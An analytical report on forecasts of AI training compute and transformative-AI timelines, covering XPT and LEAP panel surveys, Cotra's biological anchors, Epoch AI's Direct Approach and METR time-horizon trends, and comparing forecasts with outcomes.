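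If compute for the largest training run grew 1.3× a year, it would reach 5 × 10^26 FLOP around the end of 2036. xAI used about that much to train Grok 4 in 2025. The calculation is rough because multiplying two medians does not generally give the median of the product, and because large developers pay less than the retail price. Tripling the FLOP per dollar to allow for their discounts would make the date only about four years earlier.

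In the superforecasters' forecast, better algorithms add more to the growth of effective compute than spending and hardware combined, and spending adds little. A halving time of 1.6 years means that algorithmic efficiency grows 1.5× a year. With spending and hardware included, effective compute would roughly double every year. These forecasts produce much later dates for transformative AI in both Cotra's model and Epoch AI's, and in both, slow spending growth accounts for more of the delay than any other XPT input.

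## What do expert panels predict now?

The Forecasting Research Institute's Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) fixes some weaknesses of the 2022 tournament (XPT). Very few AI specialists answered the XPT's questions about AI inputs, whereas LEAP has hundreds of experts. Its organisers can also repeat questions to see whether forecasts have changed. The panel has forecast electricity use, data-centre capacity and investment. These forecasts are only indirect evidence about training compute, but they suggest slower growth than trend modellers have measured.

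### Who is on the panel?

The institute launched LEAP in June 2025 and plans to run surveys about once a month for at least three years. Murphy and colleagues count 339 experts who completed at least one of the first three surveys: 76 computer scientists, 76 people from the AI industry, 68 economists and 119 policy researchers. The panel also includes 60 superforecasters and about 1,400 members of the US public.

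The organisers wanted experts policymakers would be likely to consult. They drew up lists of highly cited AI researchers, economists who study technology, contributors to leading models, and staff of think tanks such as RAND and Brookings. The lists had about 4,000 names, and 280 of those people (7%) completed a survey. Invited experts could also recommend others.

So few people took part that the results could be skewed if those who did hold unusual views. Among respondents, 28% had ties to effective altruism, a movement in which many people worry about AI risk, compared with 14% of invitees. Only 8% of respondents worked at a top AI lab, compared with 18% of invitees. Murphy and colleagues gave extra weight to under-represented groups and found that their main results barely changed. But weighting corrects only for characteristics that the organisers measured, so the results could still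 be skewed if sceptics and enthusiasts with the same job and background weren't equally likely to respond.

Experts earn $2,000 for a full year of surveys, and all panelists can win prizes for accuracy. Each survey has five or six questions. The median expert spends 44 minutes on it, and the median superforecaster spends 90.

For most quantities, panelists give a median and the 25th and 75th percentiles. The answers therefore show both how far apart the panelists' medians are and how wide a range each panelist considers plausible.

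### Electricity, data centres and investment

In August and September 2025, 277 experts and 58 superforecasters predicted what percentage of US electricity consumption would go to training and running AI systems. The share at the time was about 1%. The table shows their forecasts, from LEAP's *Wave 2* (2025).

| AI's share of US electricity | 2027 | 2030 | 2040 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median expert | 4% | 7% | 12% |
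| Middle half of experts' medians | 3–6.4% | 5–10% | 8–20% |
| Typical expert's 25th to 75th percentile | 2–7% | 4.5–12% | 6–20% |
| Median superforecaster | 3% | 6% | 10% |
| Middle half of superforecasters' medians | 2–4% | 3.7–8% | 6–15% |

The public's answers were similar to the experts'. A 7% share would be about one and a half times what all US data centres used for all purposes in 2025. But the experts expected growth to slow sharply. Their median forecasts imply that AI's share would quadruple in about two years, then grow by 20% a year from 2027 to 2030 and by 5.5% a year in the 2030s.

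Panelists with low forecasts pointed to the difficulty of getting permits and transmission lines, and to AI companies' losses. Some noted that electric vehicles would increase total electricity consumption, so AI's share could stay small even if its own use rose quickly. They also expected more efficient chips and algorithms to save power. Panelists with high forecasts replied that developers would use any savings to run more computation. XPT participants had disagreed in the same way about training costs.

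The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports forecasts, collected in November and December 2025, of the total capacity of the world's hyperscale data centres. Under the International Energy Agency's definition, which it uses, such a data centre has a capacity of 100 megawatts and consumes as much electricity as 100,000 households. The agency estimated total capacity in 2024 at 36 gigawatts. The median forecast for the end of 2030 is 92 gigawatts among experts, 86 among superforecasters and 83 among the public, which implies growth of 15% to 17% a year from 2024.

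The institute's summary gives only the medians, but all three are well within the agency's projection of 62 to 108 gigawatts. Many panelists started from institutional projections when they answered the electricity question, and they may have done the same here.

The companies' plans are much more ambitious. OpenAI alone aims to grow from 1.9 gigawatts in 2025 to 30 in 2030. If its sites count as hyperscale, as most probably would, that growth would be half of the 56 gigawatts that the median expert expects the whole world to add between 2024 and 2030. Either the panel expects OpenAI to fall well short of its target, or many panelists did not have such plans in mind.

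The investment question is the least useful of the three for predicting compute. It asked about global private AI investment as reported by Our World in Data. According to Murphy and colleagues, the median expert expected $260 billion in 2030, twice the $130 billion reported for 2024. A typical expert gave a 25% chance of $175 billion or less and a 25% chance of $400 billion or more. Even the higher figure is far below companies' current AI capital spending of nearly $1 trillion a year. But the series may leave out spending by listed companies, internal research and data centre construction, where most spending on chips is recorded.

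### What do these forecasts imply for training compute?

Training compute does not appear among the 14 measures of AI progress that Murphy and colleagues analyse from the first three surveys, or in the published highlights of the later surveys on AI research, timelines and major risks. Anyone who wants the panel's view of it has to work from electricity:

*growth in AI computing = growth in electricity used × growth in computation per unit of electricity*

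If AI's share of US electricity rises from 1% to 7% in five years, it grows about 1.5× a year. At OpenAI, better hardware has recently increased the computing power per unit of electricity by about 1.3× a year. At these rates, the total computing power that AI uses in the United States would grow about 1.9× a year, ignoring the slow growth in total electricity consumption. If the share instead reaches 12% in 2030, a typical expert's 75th percentile, computing power would grow 2.1× a year. Both rates are below the 2.5× a year at which sales of AI computing power have grown since 2024.

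The largest training run could still grow much faster than the world's total AI computing power. Manufacturers had sold the equivalent of roughly 11 million H100 chips by mid-2025, enough to perform about 3 × 10^28 FLOP in four months. Grok 4's training run, at 5 × 10^26 FLOP, used about 1.5% of that. If world AI computing power grows 1.9× a year and the largest run grows 5×, the run's share grows 2.6× a year and reaches 100% in late 2029. The largest run's growth would have to slow well before then, because developers also need chips for research and for serving customers. The panel's electricity forecasts are therefore hard to reconcile with 5× growth through 2030, but they barely constrain growth over the next two years.

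Forecasters also need to know how developers will divide their compute between models. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) combines investment with the distribution of compute across training runs, and projects 10 notable models above 10^26 FLOP by 2026 and more than 200 by 2030. LEAP's questions on investment and power are relevant to total compute, but not to how it will be divided between models.

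The LEAP forecasts are hard to compare with the XPT's for the same reason. The XPT superforecasters' answers in 2022 implied that compute for the largest run would grow about 1.3× a year. The LEAP forecasts imply faster growth, but in total compute. They probably reflect more optimism about AI spending than in 2022, though the two questions are too different to measure the change.

### How do the groups compare?

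Murphy and colleagues compared superforecasters and the public with experts on 68 forecasts from the first three surveys, counting each date and percentile separately. Superforecasters were statistically indistinguishable from experts on 69% of the forecasts, expected less progress on 26% and more on 4%. The public expected less progress than experts on 71%.

Group size explains part of that contrast. With about 60 superforecasters, a moderate difference can fail to reach statistical significance, while with more than 1,000 members of the public, a small one can reach it. Comparing randomly chosen pairs of respondents avoids this problem. When an expert is paired with a superforecaster, the expert is more likely to be the one who expects faster progress, by about 10 percentage points. When an expert is paired with a member of the public, the margin is 16 points. Experts are thus closer to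 superforecasters than to the public, but by less than the first set of percentages suggests.

Experts and superforecasters differed widely on a few questions. The median expert expected autonomous vehicles to provide 20% of US ride-hailing trips in 2030, while the median superforecaster expected 8%. But superforecasters expected AI-discovered drugs to make up 45% of sales of recently approved drugs in 2040, while experts expected 25%.

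The experts' forecasts differed little by profession. Murphy and colleagues ran 408 comparisons between pairs of professions, and 7.8% were statistically significant, not much more than the 5% expected by chance. Economists were not systematically more sceptical than computer scientists, and industry employees were not systematically more optimistic. However, groups of about 70 people are too small to rule out modest differences.

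By spring 2026, superforecasters were predicting slightly faster progress than the experts on some questions about capabilities. The table shows median forecasts that the Forecasting Research Institute collected between 20 April and 11 May. A time horizon is how long a skilled human needs for tasks that an AI system completes at a given success rate. The time horizon questions used METR's software tasks and a success rate of 80%.

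| Question | Experts | Superforecasters | Public |
|---|---|---|---|
| Longest time horizon by the end of 2026 | 3.4 hours | 3.5 hours | 3 hours |
| Year in which it reaches 8 hours | 2030 | 2028 | 2037 |
| Year of AGI, if it arrives before 2100 | 2050 | 2047 | – |

METR measured a time horizon of just over three hours before the survey had even closed, so the forecasts for 2026 already looked low.

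### When does the panel expect AGI?

The organisers set a demanding test for AGI. In every occupation that is not mainly physical, a commercially available system must outperform professionals at the 90th percentile on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks. It must also cost no more than five times as much to run as equivalent human labour. Panelists gave the probability that, before 2100, more than half of the panel would agree that such a system exists. They then gave the year they expected this, assuming it happens.

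The median answer to the first question was 80% among both experts and superforecasters. The median expert's year was 2050, with a 25% chance of 2039 or earlier and a 75% chance of 2065 or earlier. These dates leave out the 20% chance that AGI does not arrive this century. Multiplying by 0.8 gives rough unconditional probabilities:

| By | If AGI arrives before 2100 | Unconditional |
|---|---|---|
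| 2039 | 25% | 20% |
| 2050 | 50% | 40% |
| 2065 | 75% | 60% |

By this calculation, the experts' probability of AGI passes 50% in the late 2050s, not in 2050. The date is approximate because the calculation combines medians from different questions, but the difference of several years between the two dates is larger than the gap between experts and superforecasters.

### Have the forecasts changed?

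The same survey repeated a question from summer 2025 about AI's impact on society by 2040. Panelists assigned probabilities to the levels of the Technological Richter Scale, which the forecaster Nate Silver devised to rank technologies by importance. Credit cards are at level 7 ("technology of the decade"), electricity at level 8 ("century"), agriculture at level 9 ("millennium") and the rise of humans at level 10 ("epoch").

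Among people who answered both times, the average expected level rose from 7.86 to 8.06 for experts and from 7.50 to 7.89 for superforecasters. The public's average barely moved, from 7.18 to 7.25. The gap between experts and superforecasters halved in nine months because the superforecasters' average rose more. The level that superforecasters most often considered most likely changed from "technology of the decade" in 2025 to "technology of the century" in 2026.

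These average changes are modest for a period of rapid progress, but many individual forecasts moved further. About three quarters of the participants stayed within one level of their earlier forecast, while 15% raised theirs by more than one level and 11% lowered theirs by more than one. The scale is also roughly logarithmic, so a rise of 0.2 is larger than it looks, but nobody can measure a technology's level precisely enough to say how much larger.

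### How much do the experts disagree?

A median of 7% for AI's share of electricity could come from a panel that agrees or from one that is deeply divided. To separate disagreement from uncertainty, Murphy and colleagues fitted a probability distribution to each expert's percentiles and pooled the results. The variance of the pooled distribution has two parts:

*total variance = average variance of each expert's forecast + variance of the experts' mean forecasts*

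The variance in the forecasts comes from experts' uncertainty about their own forecasts and from their disagreement with one another. Across all the questions that allowed this calculation, disagreement accounted for 51% of the variance and individual uncertainty for 49%. Even if discussion brought every expert to the same central forecast, about half of the variance would remain. The exact split depends on the shape of the fitted curves, because three percentiles give little information about how much probability an expert assigns to extreme outcomes.

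Disagreement among experts accounted for 46% of the variance in forecasts of AI's share of US electricity in 2040. The top tenth of experts gave medians above 30%, while the bottom quarter gave 8% or less. The overall median was 12%, but a planner who used only that figure would ignore a substantial group of experts who expect more than twice that share. The experts' written explanations also differed widely. One thought the past three years of progress could lead to highly autonomous systems within five more years, while another called the rapid-progress scenario "unhinged".

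### The dispute over the scenario question

LEAP's first survey described slow, moderate and rapid scenarios for AI progress by the end of 2030. In the slow scenario, AI is a widely useful assistant but does not transform society. In the rapid one, it writes novels worthy of a Pulitzer Prize, does years of research in days or weeks and independently develops cures for cancer. The organisers asked what percentage of LEAP panelists would say, at the end of 2030, that each scenario best described AI progress.

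On average, the experts expected 23% of the panel to call progress rapid. This is not the same as the probability of the rapid scenario, because someone certain that progress will be moderate might still expect a tenth of the panel to call it rapid, and should then answer 10%. The first version of Murphy and colleagues' report, from November 2025, nevertheless presented the 23% as the chance that the world would most closely match the rapid scenario.

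More generally, let p be the probability of rapid progress, a the share of panelists who would choose "rapid" if it happened, and b the share who would choose it if it did not. Then

*expected share = p × a + (1 − p) × b*

If a is 60% and b is 20%, an expected share of 23% implies that p is 7.5%. If a stays at 60% but b is 5%, p is about 33%. The expected share equals p for every value of p only if the panel would be unanimous and correct, with a at 100% and b at zero. That is unlikely, given how much the panel disagrees about everything else.

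Readers raised the problem in comments on the Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP*, and the pseudonymous writer titotal published a detailed explanation of the error. The institute revised the report and the post.

The public expected less progress than experts on most questions, but its average answer for the rapid scenario was higher, at 26%. Reading the answers as expected shares of votes may also explain this difference. Members of the public were predicting what LEAP's panelists would say, not how fast AI would progress, and they may have expected other panelists to be more enthusiastic than they were themselves.

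Murphy and colleagues cited the 23% as evidence that experts expect slower progress than the heads of AI companies. Anthropic's Dario Amodei, for example, predicted in January 2025 that AI would be better than almost all humans at almost all things by 2026 or 2027. The later AGI forecasts are stronger evidence for the same conclusion. Like the 23%, they depend on the panel's future judgement, but they give the probability of a single event, that a majority will agree AGI exists.

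The Forecasting Research Institute has since asked for forecasts of catastrophe that assume slow or rapid progress, as well as an overall forecast. Its *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026) reports an overall forecast of 0.3% by 2030 and 2% by 2050 for an AI-related catastrophe. The mistake does not affect the conditional forecasts, because they take the scenario as given. However, combining them into an overall risk requires the probability of each scenario, which the 2025 vote shares do not provide.

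## How does a compute forecast become a date for transformative AI?

A compute forecast estimates how much compute developers will have each year. To turn it into a date for transformative AI, a modeller also has to estimate how much compute training such a system would take. Nobody has trained one, so this second estimate relies on analogy or extrapolation and is uncertain by many orders of magnitude.

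### From two estimates to a probability

The modeller starts with T, the number of FLOP needed to train transformative AI using the algorithms of a reference year. T is a probability distribution because nobody knows its value. The next step is to project C(t), the effective compute available for the largest training run in year t, from spending, price-performance and algorithmic efficiency. The probability for each year is the chance that C(t) has reached T:

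*P(transformative AI by year t) = P(T ≤ C(t))*

Suppose T, the effective compute needed for transformative AI, is equally likely to fall in any of the ten orders of magnitude between 10^27 and 10^37 FLOP. Once effective compute reaches 10^27 FLOP, each tenfold increase adds ten percentage points to the probability of transformative AI. The probability then reaches 50% after five years if compute grows tenfold every year, or after 20 years if it grows tenfold every four years. A different growth forecast can therefore move the 50% date by 15 years even if the estimate of T stays the same.

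### Cotra's biological anchors

In her 2020 report, Ajeya Cotra counted software as transformative if it affected the world at least as profoundly as the Industrial Revolution did. She estimated the compute needed to train it with 2020 algorithms by comparison with four biological quantities, which she called anchors:

- the computing power of the human brain, as a guide to how large the model must be
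- the amount of information in the human genome, as a guide to how many parameters training must set
- the computation a brain performs over a human lifetime
- the computation that animal brains performed over the whole of evolution

Cotra split the brain anchor into three versions because a model that must learn from tasks lasting years needs far more training than one that can learn from tasks lasting seconds. According to Epoch AI, she divided 90% of the probability among the anchors and reserved the other 10% for the possibility that all of them were much too low.

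The model gives the probability that a developer could afford enough compute, which differs slightly from the probability that transformative AI exists. Cotra expected this probability to be too high for the first few years, when developers might have the compute but lack datasets or still be testing for safety. She expected it to be too low after about 50 years, by which time someone would probably have found a completely different way to build transformative AI. For the years in between, she used it as a rough estimate of when transformative AI would arrive. Her best-guess inputs gave about 46% by 2050, and she put her own median at 2050. In 2022 she moved her median to 2040.

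Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of MIRI, rejected the method because he distrusted the anchors and expected researchers to find a new paradigm that would make the calculation irrelevant. The Astral Codex Ten post *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* replies that the highest and lowest anchors roughly cancel out, so keeping only the most plausible one barely changes the dates. It adds that no such paradigm shift had occurred by 2026 and that progress had mostly followed the scaling trends Cotra relied on. This is a good defence of measuring progress in effective compute but a weaker one of the anchors, since steady growth doesn't show how much compute is enough for transformative AI. The post also concedes that the anchors' average may have landed near a sensible value by luck.

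Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research, which evaluates AI systems, argued that the model was overconfident because Cotra used single values for inputs such as the halving time of hardware prices, which left out much of the uncertainty about growth. Later revisions to the model support him. In 2023 the researcher Tom Davidson extended it to include AI speeding up its own development, which moved the median from 2053 to 2043. With inputs corrected using later data, Davidson's version gives about 2030. Cotra's original inputs had given only an 8% chance of enough compute by then.

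### Epoch AI's Direct Approach

Epoch AI replaced the biological comparisons with a test based on text. Suppose a model writes scientific papers, and a judge reads them one token at a time to decide whether a human expert wrote them. The better the model, the more text the judge needs. If the judge still can't tell after reading a whole paper, the model can probably do the intellectual work of writing one. Epoch AI considers science a strong candidate for a task that would be transformative to automate.

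Scaling laws connect this test to compute. In the law described in the section on data, L is a model's prediction error and E is the part of it that no model can remove. The difference, L − E, is also the average evidence that each token gives a perfect judge, so

*tokens a perfect judge needs ≈ ln(odds required) / (L − E)*

Epoch AI's central guess is that human judges need about 53 times as many tokens as a perfect judge. It also guesses that a transformative model would have to fool a human for about 21,000 tokens, which corresponds to about 400 for a perfect judge. If "reliably" means odds of ten to one, L − E must fall to about 0.006. Under the scaling law Epoch AI used, a balanced training run would need roughly 10^34 FLOP to reach that value.

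The result is extremely sensitive to the guesses. With the exponents in that law, the required compute grows with about the 6.5th power of the number of tokens a perfect judge needs. Epoch AI calls the slowness of human judges perhaps its most subjective input and gives it a central 70% range of 10 to 290. Across that range alone, the required compute varies by more than nine orders of magnitude.

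AI could transform the economy without imitating human experts this closely, because developers may find a more efficient way to automate reasoning. Epoch AI therefore treats the result as a soft upper bound and reduces the number of orders of magnitude between each estimate and 10^25 FLOP to five sevenths of the original. This lowers a requirement of 10^34 FLOP to about 3 × 10^31, a reduction of several hundredfold. Lowering the estimates is reasonable, but the size of the adjustment is another guess. Epoch AI also removes some probability from the lowest values, since training runs of about 10^25 FLOP had not produced transformative AI.

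The rest of the model is a simulation in which each run draws a compute requirement, growth rates for spending and algorithmic efficiency, and limits on both. The probability of transformative AI by a given year is the share of runs in which effective compute has passed the requirement by then. The median date was 2036 in mid-2023 and is 2029 after later updates, with probabilities of 57% by 2030 and 85% by 2050. The date moved partly because Epoch AI switched from the spending trend for only the very largest training runs to the trend for all significant ones. The documentation gives this spending growth as 146% to 246% a year in the main text but a mean of 63% in the appendix. Epoch AI warns that the outputs show what a well-informed extrapolation would predict and are not its researchers' overall view.

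Sarma and colleagues report that compute-based models in general now have central estimates in the 2030s. They recommend that independent institutions test these models' core assumptions and compare their predictions with outcomes, as happens with climate and economic models.

### Replacing the inputs

The superforecasters in the XPT expected much slower growth in spending than either model assumed. To see how much this matters, Hadshar and the Forecasting Research Institute put the tournament's forecasts into both models and left the compute requirements unchanged. The table shows the results Hadshar reports for Cotra's model.

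| Inputs to Cotra's model | Enough compute by 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 | Median date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cotra's best guess | 8% | 46% | 78% | 2050 |
| Superforecasters, median | 3% | 20% | 60% | about 2090 |
| Superforecasters, fastest growth | 6% | 32% | 71% | about 2065 |
| Superforecasters, slowest growth | 1% | 7% | 31% | after 2100 |

The fast and slow cases use the ends of the superforecasters' 90% intervals for every input at once. The XPT experts' forecasts gave similar results, except that their fastest case reached 51% by 2050, the only case to exceed Cotra's.

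For the Direct Approach, Hadshar used the mid-2023 version and averaged five simulations.

| Inputs to the Direct Approach | Transformative AI by 2050 | By 2070 | By 2100 | Median date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI's defaults | 70% | 76% | 80% | 2036 |
| Superforecasters | 38% | 53% | 66% | 2065 |
| Experts | 49% | 65% | 74% | 2052 |

The superforecasters' inputs delay the median by about 40 years in Cotra's model and 29 in Epoch AI's Direct Approach. The choice of model matters almost as much. The same inputs give a median of 2090 in Cotra's model and 2065 in the Direct Approach. The dates differ partly because the two models require different amounts of compute and partly because the XPT had no hardware forecast that fitted the Direct Approach.

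### Where the 40 years come from

If spending and FLOP per dollar double every S and H years, physical compute grows by

*0.301 × (1/S + 1/H) orders of magnitude a year*

where 0.301 is log₁₀ 2. Cotra used 2.5 years for both, which gives 0.24 orders of magnitude a year. The superforecasters' forecasts imply 8.4 years for spending and 4.1 for price-performance, which gives 0.11. Over the 25 years from 2025 to 2050, Cotra's rate adds 6.0 orders of magnitude and the superforecasters' adds 2.7.

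The superforecasters also started from a lower level. Cotra's 2020 inputs implied that the largest training run in 2025 would use about 4 × 10^26 FLOP, while the superforecasters' figure for 2024 was about 2.5 × 10^25, or 1.2 orders of magnitude lower. By 2050 the total gap is about 4.5 orders of magnitude, or a factor of 30,000. Cotra's spending cap narrows this gap slightly, because doubling $1 billion every 2.5 years would give $1 trillion by 2050, above her limit of 1% of the largest economy's output.

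The superforecasters expect faster algorithmic progress than Cotra does, which would partly offset their lower forecast for physical compute. Their median halving time is 1.6 years, compared with Cotra's 2 to 3.5 years. If both rates lasted until 2050, the difference would make up between 0.9 and 2.6 orders of magnitude, at most a little over half of the gap in physical compute.

Even that overstates the effect, because Cotra limited how far better algorithms could lower the requirement. She forecast algorithmic progress separately for each anchor, reasoning that if the requirement is already low, as the lifetime anchor suggests, there is less room to reduce it. If an anchor leaves room for a hundredfold reduction, developers would use up that room in 11 years with a halving time of 1.6 years, or in 20 years with a halving time of three years. They would reach the limit before 2050 in both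 cases, so the faster rate would make no difference by then.

In a robustness check, Hadshar lengthened the superforecasters' halving time to 2.7 years to match Cotra's adjustment for narrow benchmarks, and the results barely changed.

### Why did superforecasters give only 3.75%?

With the superforecasters' inputs, Cotra's model gives about a 35% chance of enough compute for transformative AI by 2070, and the Direct Approach gives a 53% chance of transformative AI by then. But when the organisers surveyed the superforecasters after the tournament, their median probability of transformative AI by 2070 was 3.75%. The experts' answer was 16%, while the Direct Approach gives 65% with their inputs.

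About 30 superforecasters supplied the inputs, while 78 answered the survey. This difference doesn't explain the gap, because using only the inputs from those who did both still gives 35%.

Different definitions of transformative AI explain some of the gap. The survey counted AI as transformative only if world output in some year exceeded its previous annual record by more than 15%. Cotra's definition, a comparison with the Industrial Revolution, is less precise and perhaps easier to meet. The survey also asked about AGI, defined as cheap AI that can fully substitute for human labour or that transforms the world to a comparable degree. The superforecasters gave AGI a 13% chance of arriving by 2070, still far below 35%.

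The superforecasters disagreed with the model itself as well as with Cotra's inputs. If transformative AI requires the compute in the model, a 35% chance of having that much compute by 2070 and a 3.75% chance of transformative AI by then imply only about a one in nine chance of transformative AI in a world that has the compute. Cotra treated the probability of enough compute and the probability of transformative AI as roughly equal over that period. The superforecasters may have thought that the true compute requirement was much higher, or that other obstacles would prevent explosive growth.

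Their tournament answers support the second explanation. Hadshar (2023) reports in *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?* that the median superforecaster gave a 20.5% chance that the philosopher Nick Bostrom would affirm by 2050 that AGI exists, and a 75% chance that he would do so by 2100. These are close to the model's 20% and 60%. Many superforecasters therefore seem to have found very capable AI plausible this century while doubting that it would make the world economy grow by 15% in a year.

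The 3.75% figure is imprecise, though. The survey did not reward accuracy or include discussion. Its answers were also inconsistent, since the median probability of 15% growth by 2100 was 3%, lower than the probability by 2070. ChatGPT came out as the survey began, but if that affected the answers, it should have raised them.

### Forecasting the length of tasks

Some newer models forecast what AI can do, using METR's time horizon. For each AI system, METR fits a curve relating its success rate on tasks to the time skilled humans needed for them. The 50% time horizon is the task length at which the curve crosses 50%. Researchers can check a forecast of time horizons within months, whereas nobody can observe the compute requirement for transformative AI until someone has met it.

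To get a date for transformative AI, a forecaster still has to choose a threshold, such as the length of tasks AI must be able to complete before it could take over most AI research. Astral Codex Ten reports that the AI 2027 team put this length between a few weeks and a few months. Using such a threshold replaces uncertainty about FLOP with uncertainty about how long and realistic the tasks must be.

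Horizons doubled every seven months from 2019 to 2025, while compute also grew exponentially. Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, asked what would happen to this trend if compute growth slowed. Their model has two parts. In the first, the time horizon depends on effective training compute:

*growth of time horizon = γ × (growth of training compute + growth of algorithmic efficiency)*

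In the second, growth in algorithmic efficiency is proportional to growth in the compute used for experiments, and the number of researchers, human or AI, has no effect. If training and experiments keep fixed shares of a developer's compute, horizon growth is proportional to total compute growth, so halving compute growth halves horizon growth.

Whitfill and colleagues tested the first part on two families of open models, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5, whose members differ mainly in size. On logarithmic scales, the horizon rose with compute in nearly a straight line across about four orders of magnitude, though it flattened somewhat at the top. They estimated γ at about 0.45, so ten times the compute with the same algorithms makes the horizon about 2.8 times as long. They inferred most of the horizons from other benchmarks and did not consider two model families decisive evidence.

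For future compute, they used OpenAI's own spending projections, as reported in the press in September 2025. In these, growth stays close to its historical rate until about 2028 and then slows. The model gives the following delays compared with simply extending the old trend:

| Milestone | Delay |
|---|---|
| One-week tasks at 50% success | 2 years |
| One-month tasks at 50% success | 4 years (2033 instead of 2029) |
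| One-month tasks at 80% success | 7 years |

The slowdown delays harder milestones more because more of the progress towards them comes after it begins. If the flattening in the data is real, and extra compute lengthens horizons less and less, the delay for one-week tasks grows from two years to seven.

### Has the slowdown model survived 2026?

METR has since measured much faster growth than the old trend. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that horizons now double about every 3.6 months and that public models reach up to 27 hours at 50% success on METR's new, harder tasks. A month of full-time work is about 167 hours, or 2.6 doublings above 27 hours. At the current rate, AI would reach one-month tasks around September 2027, before the slowdown in OpenAI's projection begins. The slowdown would then delay only longer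 tasks or higher success rates.

The faster trend is also a problem for the theory. Shortening the horizon's doubling time from seven months to 3.6 months raises its growth from 3.3× to 10× a year. If horizon growth were proportional to compute growth, a developer whose compute had been growing 4× a year would now need it to grow about 15× a year. OpenAI's compute has grown about 4× a year, so something other than compute must have sped up progress.

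One possible explanation is a temporary boost from reinforcement learning. *METR Time Horizons*, a forum post from early 2026, had already noted growth of about 10× a year. It predicted a return to a slower pace in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning used a sizable share of compute, because developers could then no longer expand it faster than their total compute. METR's November figure shows no slowdown yet, but the prediction runs to the end of 2027.

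AI's own contribution to research is another candidate, and it could undermine the model's central assumption. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined this contribution at one company. According to the summary in Mowshowitz (2026), *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, METR estimates that capabilities at Anthropic have recently advanced about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with an interval of 1.3 to 3 times, and attributes most of the acceleration to AI doing research. Outsiders cannot check this properly because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

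If METR is right, extra research labour can speed up progress considerably without a matching increase in compute. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, concludes that this rules out the strongest claims about compute bottlenecks. He still thinks compute could become a bottleneck later, when AI does much more of the research and the remaining work depends on large experiments.

Whitfill and colleagues anticipated part of this objection. They say their model excludes a self-sustaining software explosion and holds only until one starts. When they added human researchers as an input, halving compute growth reduced horizon growth by 45% instead of 50%. But they assumed staff would grow 1.6× a year, and AI labour can grow much faster. The model is still useful for estimating the effect of a compute slowdown if AI labour stopped contributing much to progress, but its dates now look too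 late as a central forecast.

### How far can the time-horizon trend be trusted?

Measurement error probably does not explain the rapid growth in time horizons. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalysed the data to allow for uncertainty in how long the tasks take humans. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation. The horizons are less certain, and a systematic error in the human times could make them 2.3 times too high or too low. At the current pace, an error of that size would shift the estimated date of a milestone by only about four months.

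But multiplying task length by the same factor does not always add the same difficulty. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, analysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that difficulty hardly increases between 2 and 30 minutes. Going from 3-minute to 30-minute tasks is therefore much easier than going from 30-minute to 5-hour tasks. Part of the earlier growth in time horizons came from crossing this easier range. The best models have now passed it, and beyond it difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of task length, so the finding casts more doubt on the older trend than on the recent one.

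A more serious objection is that METR's tasks may not resemble real work. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares projections of METR's trend with data that OpenAI and Google published on their own staff's use of AI. The projected horizon at 80% success for September 2026 was 26.7 hours, which is 133 times Naam's central estimate from OpenAI's data (about 12 minutes) and 177 times his estimate from Google's (about 9 minutes). The gap shrank to 33-fold and 41-fold when he matched the projections to the specific models the companies used. He also acknowledges the counterargument that some of the tasks given to AI at work may have been impossible.

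A constant gap would delay milestones without changing the trend. A 33-fold gap is five doublings, or about a year and a half at the current rate, and a 133-fold gap is about two years. But Naam finds that the gap is widening, because OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly than projected between June and October 2026. If this continues, a date based on METR's trend could be wrong by far more than two years, though four months of data from one company are too little to establish a different growth rate.

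Other evidence suggests that progress is uneven. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), summarizing METR's November update, reports that METR staff found none of the evaluations AI systems designed for them useful, and that the systems were worse than humans at scoring philosophical arguments. Epoch AI found that the recent acceleration was concentrated in programming and mathematics, where reinforcement learning works best. The fast trend is the better guide to when AI research will be automated if that mostly requires programming. But if it also requires judgement about which experiments are worth running, an AI could pass the one-month mark on METR's tasks well before it could do a researcher's job.

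## Whose forecasts have been accurate?

Extrapolations of past growth have predicted the cost and size of training runs better than the superforecasters in the 2022 tournament (XPT) did. Most groups have also underestimated AI capabilities, although respondents to a survey at the end of 2024 came close on several benchmarks. The forecasts most relevant to catastrophe concern dates decades away, so nobody can score them yet.

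### Spending and compute

The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives no outcomes for the XPT questions on spending, hardware prices and training efficiency, but outside estimates allow a rough check. The table includes both versions of Cotra's forecast because in 2022 she raised her estimate of FLOP per dollar almost tenfold.

| Quantity | Superforecasters, for 2024 | Cotra in 2020, for 2025 | Cotra in 2022, for 2025 | Later estimate |
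|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cost of the largest run | $35 million | $1 billion | $1 billion | about $1.25 billion (Grok 4, 2025) |
| FLOP per dollar | 7 × 10^17 | 4 × 10^17 | 3.8 × 10^18 | 4 × 10^17 (rented chips) |
| Compute of the largest run | 2.5 × 10^25 | 4 × 10^26 | 3.8 × 10^27 | 5 × 10^26 (Grok 4, 2025) |

xAI has not disclosed what Grok 4 cost. The figure here applies Denain and Wu's mid-range rental price and utilisation, at which 10^26 FLOP cost about $250 million. Utilisation between 15% and 35% would put the cost anywhere from $0.9 billion to $2.1 billion.

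The superforecasters' compute figure was 20 times lower than Grok 4's, but they were forecasting for a date about half a year earlier. If the record was growing 5× a year, it was about 2.2 × 10^26 FLOP at the end of 2024, or nine times their figure. Cotra's 2022 inputs were about eight times too high. These errors are so similar that uncertainty about the actual compute could change which forecast was closer. If outsiders have overestimated Grok 4's compute by a factor of three, Cotra was 23 times too high and the superforecasters were less than seven times too low. If some developer secretly completed a run of 2 × 10^27 FLOP in 2025, Cotra was only two times too high.

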